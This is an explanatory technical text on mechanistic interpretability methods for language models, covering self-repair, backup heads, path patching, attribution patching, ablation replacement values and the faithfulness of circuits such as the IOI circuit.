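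Two changes in later layers explained the gap. A later attention layer often contributed more, and in one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted it was ablated.

The second response can mask a component's effect even if no other component replaces its function. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

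Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. At every layer past 13 of 32, the compensation was incomplete on average, so ablation still had some effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work from whole layers to individual heads, and from factual prompts to general text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured:

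self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head loses its entire direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was averaged for each head over the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. A single percentage for a model's self-repair would therefore be misleading.

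Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to its length as a vector. The output of a head that strongly promotes the right token tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges what remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head's output shrinks the divisor by 2%. The remaining 14.5 grows to about 14.8, so the logit falls by about 0.2 instead of 0.5.

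Rushing and Nanda found that, for one late head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, and on all of them when they replaced the head's output with zeros. They estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers, but advise treating this figure as rough. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

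They traced another part of the repair to small sets of neurons that reduce a logit less when the head is missing, as the late MLP layers did in the Hydra study. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer often offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect, but which neuron did this varied between prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

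The deeper cause of self-repair is uncertain. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that each layer refines a draft answer held in the residual stream. On this view, if one head doesn't do a task, a later head can still respond to the signal that it needs doing. In support, they found that the backup name movers copy names on some ordinary text, and that they start doing so on IOI prompts when given the input that the regular name movers receive. But previous-token and induction heads did not seem to undergo self-repair, and the normalisation effect looks like a side effect of arithmetic. Some self-repair may therefore result only from putting the model into a state it never normally reaches.

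Self-repair often leaves enough of an effect to detect. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so their effects may still be detectable after a 70% reduction. Borderline components are easier to miss, and so are backups, which may do little until another component fails.

### Finding the backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, designed a search for backup heads. They ablate each head in the intact model and again after removing a known set of components, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. Because the method subtracts each head's original effect, a head doesn't rank highly just because it always matters.

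They tested it on the IOI circuit, where removing the three name movers cut the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. This 11% drop isn't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' 5%, because their experiment started from a higher value. The same ablation raised the direct contribution of the eight published backups from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

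The method ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To test whether any similar disturbance would activate the same heads, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the behaviour and overall change to the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers lowered the figure to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Normalisation doesn't explain the result, because holding it fixed raised the figure from 94% to 98%.

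The comparison with the published backups is less independent than it appears, because Wang and colleagues chose those heads by their direct influence on the logits after the name movers were removed. A score based on the change in direct influence did even better, at 97%. Gong and colleagues therefore also tested whether the heads they ranked highest compensate for the missing name movers. After removing the name movers, they held the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, which prevented them from responding. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the published eight and 0.27 for random sets. The published list may be missing some of the heads that compensate.

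The evidence beyond IOI is weaker. In 12 tests covering four types of head, the method's ranking agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it selected to complete an induction circuit beat random choices every time, but beat the next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight.

### Overdetermination and pre-emption

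When researchers use patching or ablation to decide whether a component caused an output, they rely on a counterfactual idea of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised: an event depends on a cause if it happens with the cause and would not have happened without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this test systematically misses redundant causes.

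In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the counterfactual test implies that neither throw caused it to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a variant called pre-emption, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives. Suzy's throw clearly caused the bottle to break, yet it would have broken without her throw.

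A neuron that saturates can create overdetermination in a network. Suppose two earlier neurons feed into it, and its activation is 0.02 when neither is active, 0.98 when one is active and 0.9999 when both are. When both are active, removing one lowers the activation by only about 0.02, but removing both lowers it by about 0.98. An experimenter who ablates one neuron at a time might conclude that neither matters.

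Backup heads are closer to pre-emption, because the name movers act first and the backups contribute little while the name movers are active. Mueller suggests that ordinary ablation will find the first cause but not the backup, though this is true only when the backup is imperfect. If the backups fully compensated for the loss of the name movers, ablating the name movers would have no effect, and the name movers would look irrelevant too.

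One could object that effects in networks are graded, so a partial cause should still have a measurable effect. Mueller replies that researchers usually set a threshold for what counts as part of a circuit, which reduces graded effects to a yes-or-no classification. Missing a few components may be acceptable if it keeps the search manageable, but the omissions won't be random if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The resulting picture will then underrepresent the more redundantly stored kinds.

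Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that parallel contributions in networks often add up, so each can be detected. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues later reported in GPT-2 small may be an example. Chen and colleagues cut individual connections into a component, which leaves its other inputs unchanged, so no dormant input could have become active in response. But later components might still have compensated for the cut, so the result isn't conclusive.

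### Tests that allow for redundancy

The most direct remedy is to ablate components together, but there are many combinations to test. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. The search is easier with pre-emption, because researchers can remove the components they already know about and look for what becomes important next, as Gong and colleagues did. That takes only two ablations per candidate. With overdetermination, there may be no known component to start from. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a set one component at a time, but it can still miss a pair whose members each appear irrelevant alone.

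Another option is to measure a component's direct effect, which later compensation can't hide. In the rock example, the equivalent is to remove Suzy's throw but still have Billy's rock miss the bottle, as it actually did. The bottle would have survived, so Suzy's throw counts as the cause. This test gives the wrong answer when both rocks hit, because Billy's would still have broken the bottle. Direct effects on logits often avoid that problem because the contributions add up and can be measured separately.

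Direct effects also miss components that work only through others, such as the S-inhibition heads, which influence the name movers, and count in full any contribution that a later layer normally cancels. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the layers that would compensate for its loss. The two measures correspond to different versions of that question, so it makes sense to report both.

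Testing in both directions often takes less compute than searching through combinations. Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising in three existing search methods and compared circuits with the same number of connections. In GPT-2 small, removing circuits found by the combined method did more damage than removing those found by noising alone, which suggests that it left fewer alternative routes. The circuits found by the combined method also varied less across searches with different random seeds. A search that uses noising to find the smallest circuit can keep one input to an OR gate and drop the others, and which one it keeps may depend on chance.

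However, denoising can miss backup components that are dormant in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to OR gates, and denoising finds every input to an OR gate if all of them are active in the clean run. A fully dormant backup writes nothing useful in that run, so copying its clean activation into the corrupted run restores nothing. Gong and colleagues prove a related result: a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based only on those measurements can distinguish them. Mueller proposes forcing inactive components to high activations as well as ablating active ones, which could reveal that a backup is able to produce the behaviour. Showing that the model would use the backup still requires disabling the components it backs up.

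## Path patching and the search for whole circuits

Ordinary patching and ablation show whether a component matters, but not which other components it works through. Overwriting a head's output changes the input of every later component, so the measured effect is the total across all paths from that head to the answer. If patching an S-inhibition head lowers the logit difference on the IOI task, the head might affect the logits directly, act through the name movers, or both. Path patching separates a component's direct effect on a chosen target from its indirect effect through other components, which lets researchers map the connections in a circuit as well as its components.

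### Path patching in four passes

Wang and colleagues developed the method to trace the IOI circuit. It tests the route from a sender, which is an attention head, to one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream. The original prompt is an IOI sentence, and the new prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names. The procedure takes four forward passes:

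1. Run the model on the new prompt and save all activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save all activations.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, with the sender set to its output from the new prompt and every other head frozen at its output from the original prompt. Recompute the MLP blocks and layer norms as usual. Record the value that each receiver would take.
4. Run it on the original prompt a last time, overwriting only the receivers with the recorded values. Recompute everything after them, including the other heads, and measure the logit difference.

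Freezing in the third pass blocks every route from sender to receiver that runs through another head, but not routes through MLPs, so "direct" here means only that no other attention head is involved. In the fourth pass the sender has its original output again, so any change in the answer must have come through the receivers.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards, averaging each effect over more than 200 prompt pairs. With the final stream as receiver, they found the three name movers and the two negative name movers. With the name movers' queries as receivers, they found the four S-inhibition heads. Using the S-inhibition heads' values as receivers, they found two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads, and using the same heads' keys, they found three more heads with less clear attention patterns. The induction heads' keys led them to the two previous-token heads.

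The researchers had to decide at each step which inputs to follow. They didn't search for heads that affect the name movers' values, because the name movers seemed to copy names straight from the tokens. They also didn't search for heads that affect the name movers' keys, because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its position to hold much information about the task. Any heads that act through those inputs would be missing from the circuit.

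When every head outside the circuit was ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This comparison with the full model is called faithfulness, and its result also depends on the replacement values used in the ablation. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came closer to the full model, with a gap in logit difference of 0.1 compared with 0.46. Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone would therefore leave out heads known to matter.

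Wang and colleagues added a completeness test to catch such omissions. It removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still perform similarly. The full circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for sets that would make the circuit and model diverge, they found gaps in logit difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The model must therefore have ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

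### Giving every path its own input

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to hypotheses about any set of paths from input to output. They illustrate it with a network that has two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

A(x) = f₀(x) + x

G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x)

The network computes A once but uses it twice, so changing A for one use also changes it for the other. The remedy is to copy each shared part of the computation until every path starts from its own copy of the input:

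G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four inputs are equal, this gives the same output as the original network. x₃ passes through both layers, x₂ skips the first, x₁ skips the second, and x₀ skips both. An experimenter can test the claim that f₁ doesn't use the output of f₀ by changing only x₃.

For example, let f₀ double its input and f₁ square its input. The reference input is 1, and the counterfactual input, which supplies the replacement values, is 0.

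| What is patched | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 12 |
| The output of f₀ everywhere (x₁ and x₃) | (0 + 1)² + 0 + 1 | 2 |
| Only the path from f₀ through f₁ (x₃) | (0 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 4 |
| Only the path from f₀ straight to the output (x₁) | (2 + 1)² + 0 + 1 | 10 |

The ordinary patch lowers the output by 10. Of that drop, 8 comes through f₁ and 2 is direct. The two parts add up exactly because the output is the sum of two branches. This exact addition would not hold if another nonlinear layer followed.

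A hypothesis in this framework is a list of important paths. Those paths receive the reference input, and all other paths receive a single shared counterfactual input. Using a different counterfactual for each path could create states that no real input produces. For example, if three components compute the same quantity and a later one averages their outputs, giving each a different input could produce an average that doesn't match the quantity for any of the three inputs.

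Two averages over many input pairs measure how well the hypothesis does:

average unexplained effect = average difference between the original output and the output with the unimportant paths patched

average total effect = average difference between the original output and the output with every path patched

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)

The difference can be any measure of dissimilarity, such as KL divergence or the absolute change in loss. The proportion can be negative if the patched network does worse than one with every path patched. Listing every path as important gives 100% by definition, so a high score is informative only if the list is short.

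### A worked case: induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this measure to test the standard account of induction heads in a small two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. According to that account, when an induction head predicts that B will follow A again, its query depends only on the current token A, its key depends on what a previous-token head wrote at B, and its value depends only on B itself.

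The researchers measured the model's loss on the actual next token, using 100,000 excerpts of web text. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the hypothesis that the two induction heads don't matter, and 100% meant matching the original loss on every token. Tested separately, the claims about values, queries and keys explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3%. Together they explained only 28.2%, and the researchers then refined the hypothesis three times.

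| Hypothesis | Change from the previous one | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | – | 28.2% |
| Positional | Adds paths from the relevant tokens through all the first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Long | Lets queries and keys use several recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Final | Adds paths that let one head repeat earlier tokens regardless of context | 73.5% |

The researchers noticed that several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so their output contains another copy of the token there. The positional refinement accounts for this copy, and it raised the score to 86.2% for values and 72.6% for queries, but only to 55.8% for keys. The researchers inferred that the keys also used earlier tokens. They found a first-layer head that attends to several recent tokens, which would let the model match longer patterns. The shortest window that worked well was three tokens.

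For the final refinement, they looked at which tokens the patched model predicted worse than the original did. Many were names that had already appeared, such as "Newport". They proposed that one of the two heads does induction and also raises the score of earlier tokens that tend to be repeated, whatever comes before them. Results on narrower sets of tokens fit this idea. The long hypothesis left 24% of the total effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, but 54% on uncommon tokens that had appeared before.

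The initial 28.2% score covers everything the two heads contribute to the loss, and some of that isn't induction. It therefore doesn't measure the share of induction that the standard account explains.

A second case shows how a well-matched counterfactual can narrow a claim. Given a prompt such as "The organization estimates that 40-", GPT-2 tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. In GPT-2 small, adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered the probability that the next token was a number from 88.1% to 82.5%, and doing the same to head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9%. Patching in the input from a prompt with a different number left it at about 88%. Both results fit the researchers' guess that these heads help detect that a number is present but don't track which number it is. A hypothesis that only the paths through two of the 144 heads matter explained 72.8% of the effect, and one that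 kept eight heads explained 98.0%. The researchers left the MLPs intact, so these figures concern only the attention heads.

### Errors that cancel, and a stricter test

Scores that average over prompts before comparing a circuit with the model can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a circuit's logit difference is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half. Its average matches the model's, even though it is wrong by 2 on every prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score has this weakness. The average unexplained effect avoids it by measuring how far the circuit's output is from the model's on each prompt before averaging.

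Cancellation can also be useful. A researcher studying how a model compares the sizes of animals may not care that it favours the more common animal name. If half the prompts ask which animal is bigger and half ask which is smaller, that preference helps on one half and hurts on the other. Comparing average losses then removes the preference from the result.

Even when each prompt is measured separately, a large error on a few rare prompts barely changes the average. The score can also miss redundant components, because it tests whether the chosen paths are sufficient. If a majority vote of many identical components determines the answer, any majority of them explains 100% of the effect, and the hypothesis can leave out the rest.

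Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a stricter test because the hypothesis must also specify what information each component passes on. The experimenter replaces a component's activation with one from any other prompt that agrees on that information. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not drop. For example, if the S-inhibition heads passed on only the position of the first "John", their outputs should be interchangeable between sentences with different names in the same positions. When Wang and colleagues made such a swap, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45, so this hypothesis would fail. Path patching is a special case of causal scrubbing that makes no claim about the content of the information. It needs only two prompts per test, fewer than causal scrubbing generally needs.

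### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a long series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph of connections and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it goes through the incoming connections one at a time:

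1. Replace the activation that passes along the connection with its value from the corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence from the full model's output.
3. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Earlier manual work had identified all 68, and they included all five types of component in the published circuit.

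ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, it did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. On the IOI task, it missed the negative name movers when it optimised the logit difference, and with KL divergence it found them only at very low thresholds. Published circuits are also an imperfect standard for judging ACDC, because the people who traced them may have missed some connections and included others that don't matter.

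As a separate check, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC and two other methods on networks whose trained weights they had reset. These networks should contain no circuit for the task. The other two methods still optimised some of these networks, which suggests that they are more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

### Estimating effects with gradients

ACDC needs a separate run for every connection it tests, and finer components multiply the cost. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching estimates all the effects for a prompt pair with two forward passes and one backward pass:

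estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the score with respect to the activation

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. The gradient comes from the clean run, so the formula extends the score's slope at that point in a straight line. Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to connections by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

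A gradient estimate is inaccurate when a function is flat at the clean value but steep elsewhere. An attention weight close to 1 is a common example. If a head splits its attention between two positions, the weight on one of them is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the difference in their match scores. Suppose a patch lowers z from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The slope at z = 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate for this change of 8 is a drop of 0.02.

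Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. In the example, five evenly spaced points give an estimated drop of 0.89, close to the true value. Using more points requires more computation.

Kramár and colleagues proposed a different remedy for attention, AtP\*, which recomputes the attention weights exactly after changing a query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps that follow. In a 12-billion-parameter model, this identified many of the important queries and keys that attribution patching had missed.

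Attribution patching can also underestimate a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% shrinks the estimated total to 0.01. AtP\* counters this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. In one test, this recovered three important neurons that the basic method had ranked far too low. Two had direct effects several times larger than their total effects, as cancellation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had a different cause, perhaps two indirect routes that cancelled. The correction helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt.

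In this approach, underestimating a component's effect matters more than overestimating it. Researchers can check the highest-ranked components with exact patches, which exposes any that don't matter, but they don't check components ranked near the bottom. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

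Relevance patching keeps the attribution formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from a different backward calculation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes rules for this calculation that treat some nonlinear parts, such as the divisor in layer normalisation, as constants. Across 100 IOI prompt pairs, the correlation with exact patching for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large was 0.956 with relevance patching, compared with 0.006 with attribution patching. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. One of the rules also holds attention weights constant, so it gives a component no credit for changing where a later head attends, even though the S-inhibition heads work this way.

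### When the straight line bends

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch. They expanded the true effect into a series:

effect = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second term takes one extra backward pass to compute and depends on all the later layers. The curvature of the patched component alone was almost uncorrelated with this term (0.04).

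This is consistent with the success of AtP\* on queries and keys. Queries and keys feed straight into the attention calculation, where the curvature is severe, whereas Zhang and Wang mainly tested the outputs of heads and MLP neurons.

A high ratio of the second term to the first suggests that an estimate is unreliable. In GPT-2 small, exact patching ranked head 4.11, one of the two previous-token heads in the IOI circuit, seventh in importance. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The ratio was 1.32, above the suggested cutoff of 0.3, and adding the second term moved the head up to 12th. However, the cutoff produces many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, it caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that inaccurate.

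Even the second-order formula can fail when δ is large, so Zhang and Wang also split the patch into five smaller steps and corrected each one. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
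| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M. Neither version helped much on factual recall, so researchers who study it still need exact patches.

### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compared methods by the circuits they produce. The tasks include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark defines faithfulness as:

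faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. Because larger circuits usually score better, the benchmark tests circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and averages their scores' distance from 1, so a lower average is better. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. For this model, the score is the chance that a method ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it.

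| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small (distance) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 (distance) | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 (distance) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Same, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
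| Same, integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the benchmark, though no method was best in every case. Ranking whole components did badly, probably because adding a component to the circuit also adds all its outgoing connections, which makes the circuit larger.

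Surprisingly, exact patching came first on GPT-2 small but did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain the poor result. Exact patching also measures one connection at a time, and removing many together can have a quite different effect, so better estimates of individual effects need not produce better circuits.

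*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduced GIM, a method for cases in which several positions hold the same information. Attention weights sum to 1, so lowering the weight on one position raises it on the others, which makes each position look unimportant by itself. GIM approximates the effect of changing several attention scores together, and it had the best results on the benchmark's circuit track when it appeared. But Zhang and Wang found that in 12 of 13 tests it was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of single components. The two results are compatible because GIM departs from single-component effects partly by design.

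More accurate estimates of single effects are still useful for deciding what to test. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* uses exact patches on a sample of components to correct the estimates for the rest. This lowered the error on single prompts by up to 26% compared with spending the same compute on checking the largest estimates. The paper also warns that accurate individual effects don't guarantee a faithful circuit. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers often rank connections with a gradient method and then confirm the important ones by patching or ablation. Because components can be redundant or interact, that confirmation should include ablating everything outside the proposed circuit at once.

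## Replacement values and activations the model never produces

To ablate everything outside a proposed circuit, a researcher has to replace the ablated components' outputs with other values. These values determine which information is removed. They can also push later layers into states they never reach on ordinary text, and the result may then reveal little about how the model normally works.

### What each replacement keeps and destroys

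Suppose an attention head writes 9 to the residual stream on half of the prompts and 11 on the other half, and the score equals that number. Three common replacements have very different effects:

| Replacement | Value | Average squared change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 101 |
| Resample: the head's output on a random prompt | 9 or 11 | 2 |
| Mean: the head's average output | 10 | 1 |

Zero ablation and mean ablation both remove the information that distinguishes the prompts, but zero ablation also removes the constant 10 that later layers normally receive. Resample ablation always uses a value that the head produces, but half the time that value is wrong for the prompt.

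Mean and resample ablation preserve what the prompts have in common. In the IOI task, every prompt calls for a name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that these two methods can therefore leave intact the mechanism that makes the model output a name, whereas zero ablation destroys it.

Mean ablation can disrupt a model more than resampling does. If a head writes −1 and 1 equally often and a later layer squares the value, the output is 1 on every prompt. Resampling the head's value leaves the output at 1, but replacing it with the mean, 0, changes the output to 0. Mean ablation would therefore make the head's variation look important even though the output doesn't depend on it.

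Counterfactual ablation replaces an activation with its value on a matched prompt, as in the noising experiments described earlier. Wang and colleagues used an average of such values to test the IOI circuit. Gaussian-noise ablation adds random numbers from a bell curve to an activation or to the token embeddings. This obscures the original information without fully removing it, and the result may be unlike anything that occurred during training.

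*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls an ablation total if the replacement is independent of the current prompt. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total, while counterfactual and noise ablation are partial because their replacements still depend on the prompt. For example, a counterfactual that replaces all the names in an IOI sentence keeps the sentence's length and its other words.

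A mean can also leak information if it comes from the input under test. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) found this in a network that models the fly's visual system. Replacing a connection's signal with its average over the same movie preserved information about that movie, so Dhawan took the averages from other movies. Averaging a head's output over the tokens of the test prompt could leak information in the same way in a transformer.

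### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or leave it with contradictory signals. If the aim is to measure how much a component matters, only deletion should count.

Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

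a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the component set to a, original model)

The average is over the prompts in the task, and L measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original's. The component's importance is the average loss when its activation is replaced with a\*. In the example with 9 and 11, using squared change as the loss, a\* is 10. In the squaring example, a\* is −1 or 1, and the importance is zero.

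No total ablation can have a lower average loss than replacing the activation with a\*, the constant with the smallest average loss. Each total ablation draws its replacement independently of the prompt, so its loss is a weighted average of the losses from individual constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. Any extra loss from another total ablation must therefore come from spoofing, since a\* carries no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do.

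There is no general formula for a\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Mueller and colleagues did the same in their benchmark, training each replacement for up to 1,000 steps, or until the loss on held-out examples stopped improving.

Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. The middle column shows the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under each of the other methods, for the median component. The last column shows how well each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

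| Replacement | Optimal loss as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost nine-tenths of the apparent importance under zero ablation came from the replacement value. The agreement between Li and Janson's optimal ablation and counterfactual ablation is encouraging, because matched prompts also limit contradictory signals, but counterfactual ablation is not a ground truth. Optimal ablation has the practical advantage of needing no matched prompts, which are hard to construct for many behaviours.

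Some spoofing may remain, since every available constant might convey something to later layers. The definition also doesn't require a\* to be a value the component ever produces. Gradient descent could find a constant that supports the task in a way the model never uses, which would make the component look less important than it is.

### Noise and the location of facts

The best-known use of noise is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to locate factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They added noise to each subject's embeddings, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and repeated each run with ten fresh noise samples. Restoring the best layer for each fact at the subject's last token raised the right answer's average probability from 8.5% to 19.5%. Their sweeps over MLP blocks pointed to the early-middle layers.

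Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts with either noise or token replacement, which uses their matched pairs of factual prompts, and then restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak barely stood out with token replacement. Across window sizes, it was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. The evidence that recall is concentrated in those layers therefore depends heavily on the corruption method. Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss the noise results as illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave the more concentrated pattern.

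The IOI circuit offered a better test because researchers already knew what many of its heads do. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by replacing it with "Mary". Head 0.10, a duplicate-token head, normally helps the model detect the repetition. Patching with noise made this head appear to harm performance when measured by probability or KL divergence, but patching with token replacement did not. The head's usual attention pattern had largely vanished in the noised run, probably because a first-layer head reads the noisy embeddings directly.

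The damage extended to later heads. The name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58 on clean prompts. Swapping "John" for "Mary" preserved this pattern with the names reversed, whereas noise split the attention between the names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement (a normalised effect of 1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda regard this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism itself as well as removing the information it uses.

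Noise had one advantage in these tests, which was that it detected both negative name movers when probability was the metric. It left the right name with a probability of 0.13, high enough for a harmful head to lower it. But the logit difference detects both heads with either corruption, so this is a weak reason to prefer noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement whenever suitable prompt pairs exist.

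### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

The 87% faithfulness score of the published IOI circuit also depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven well-known circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. The studies differed in what they ablated, what they replaced it with, and at which token positions they did so.

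Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores rose substantially. With the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. This version best matches the original hypothesis, so its distance from 100% is worrying.

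Other changes also moved the score:

- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although for connections the difference was not statistically significant.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of following the positions in the circuit, lowered the scores.
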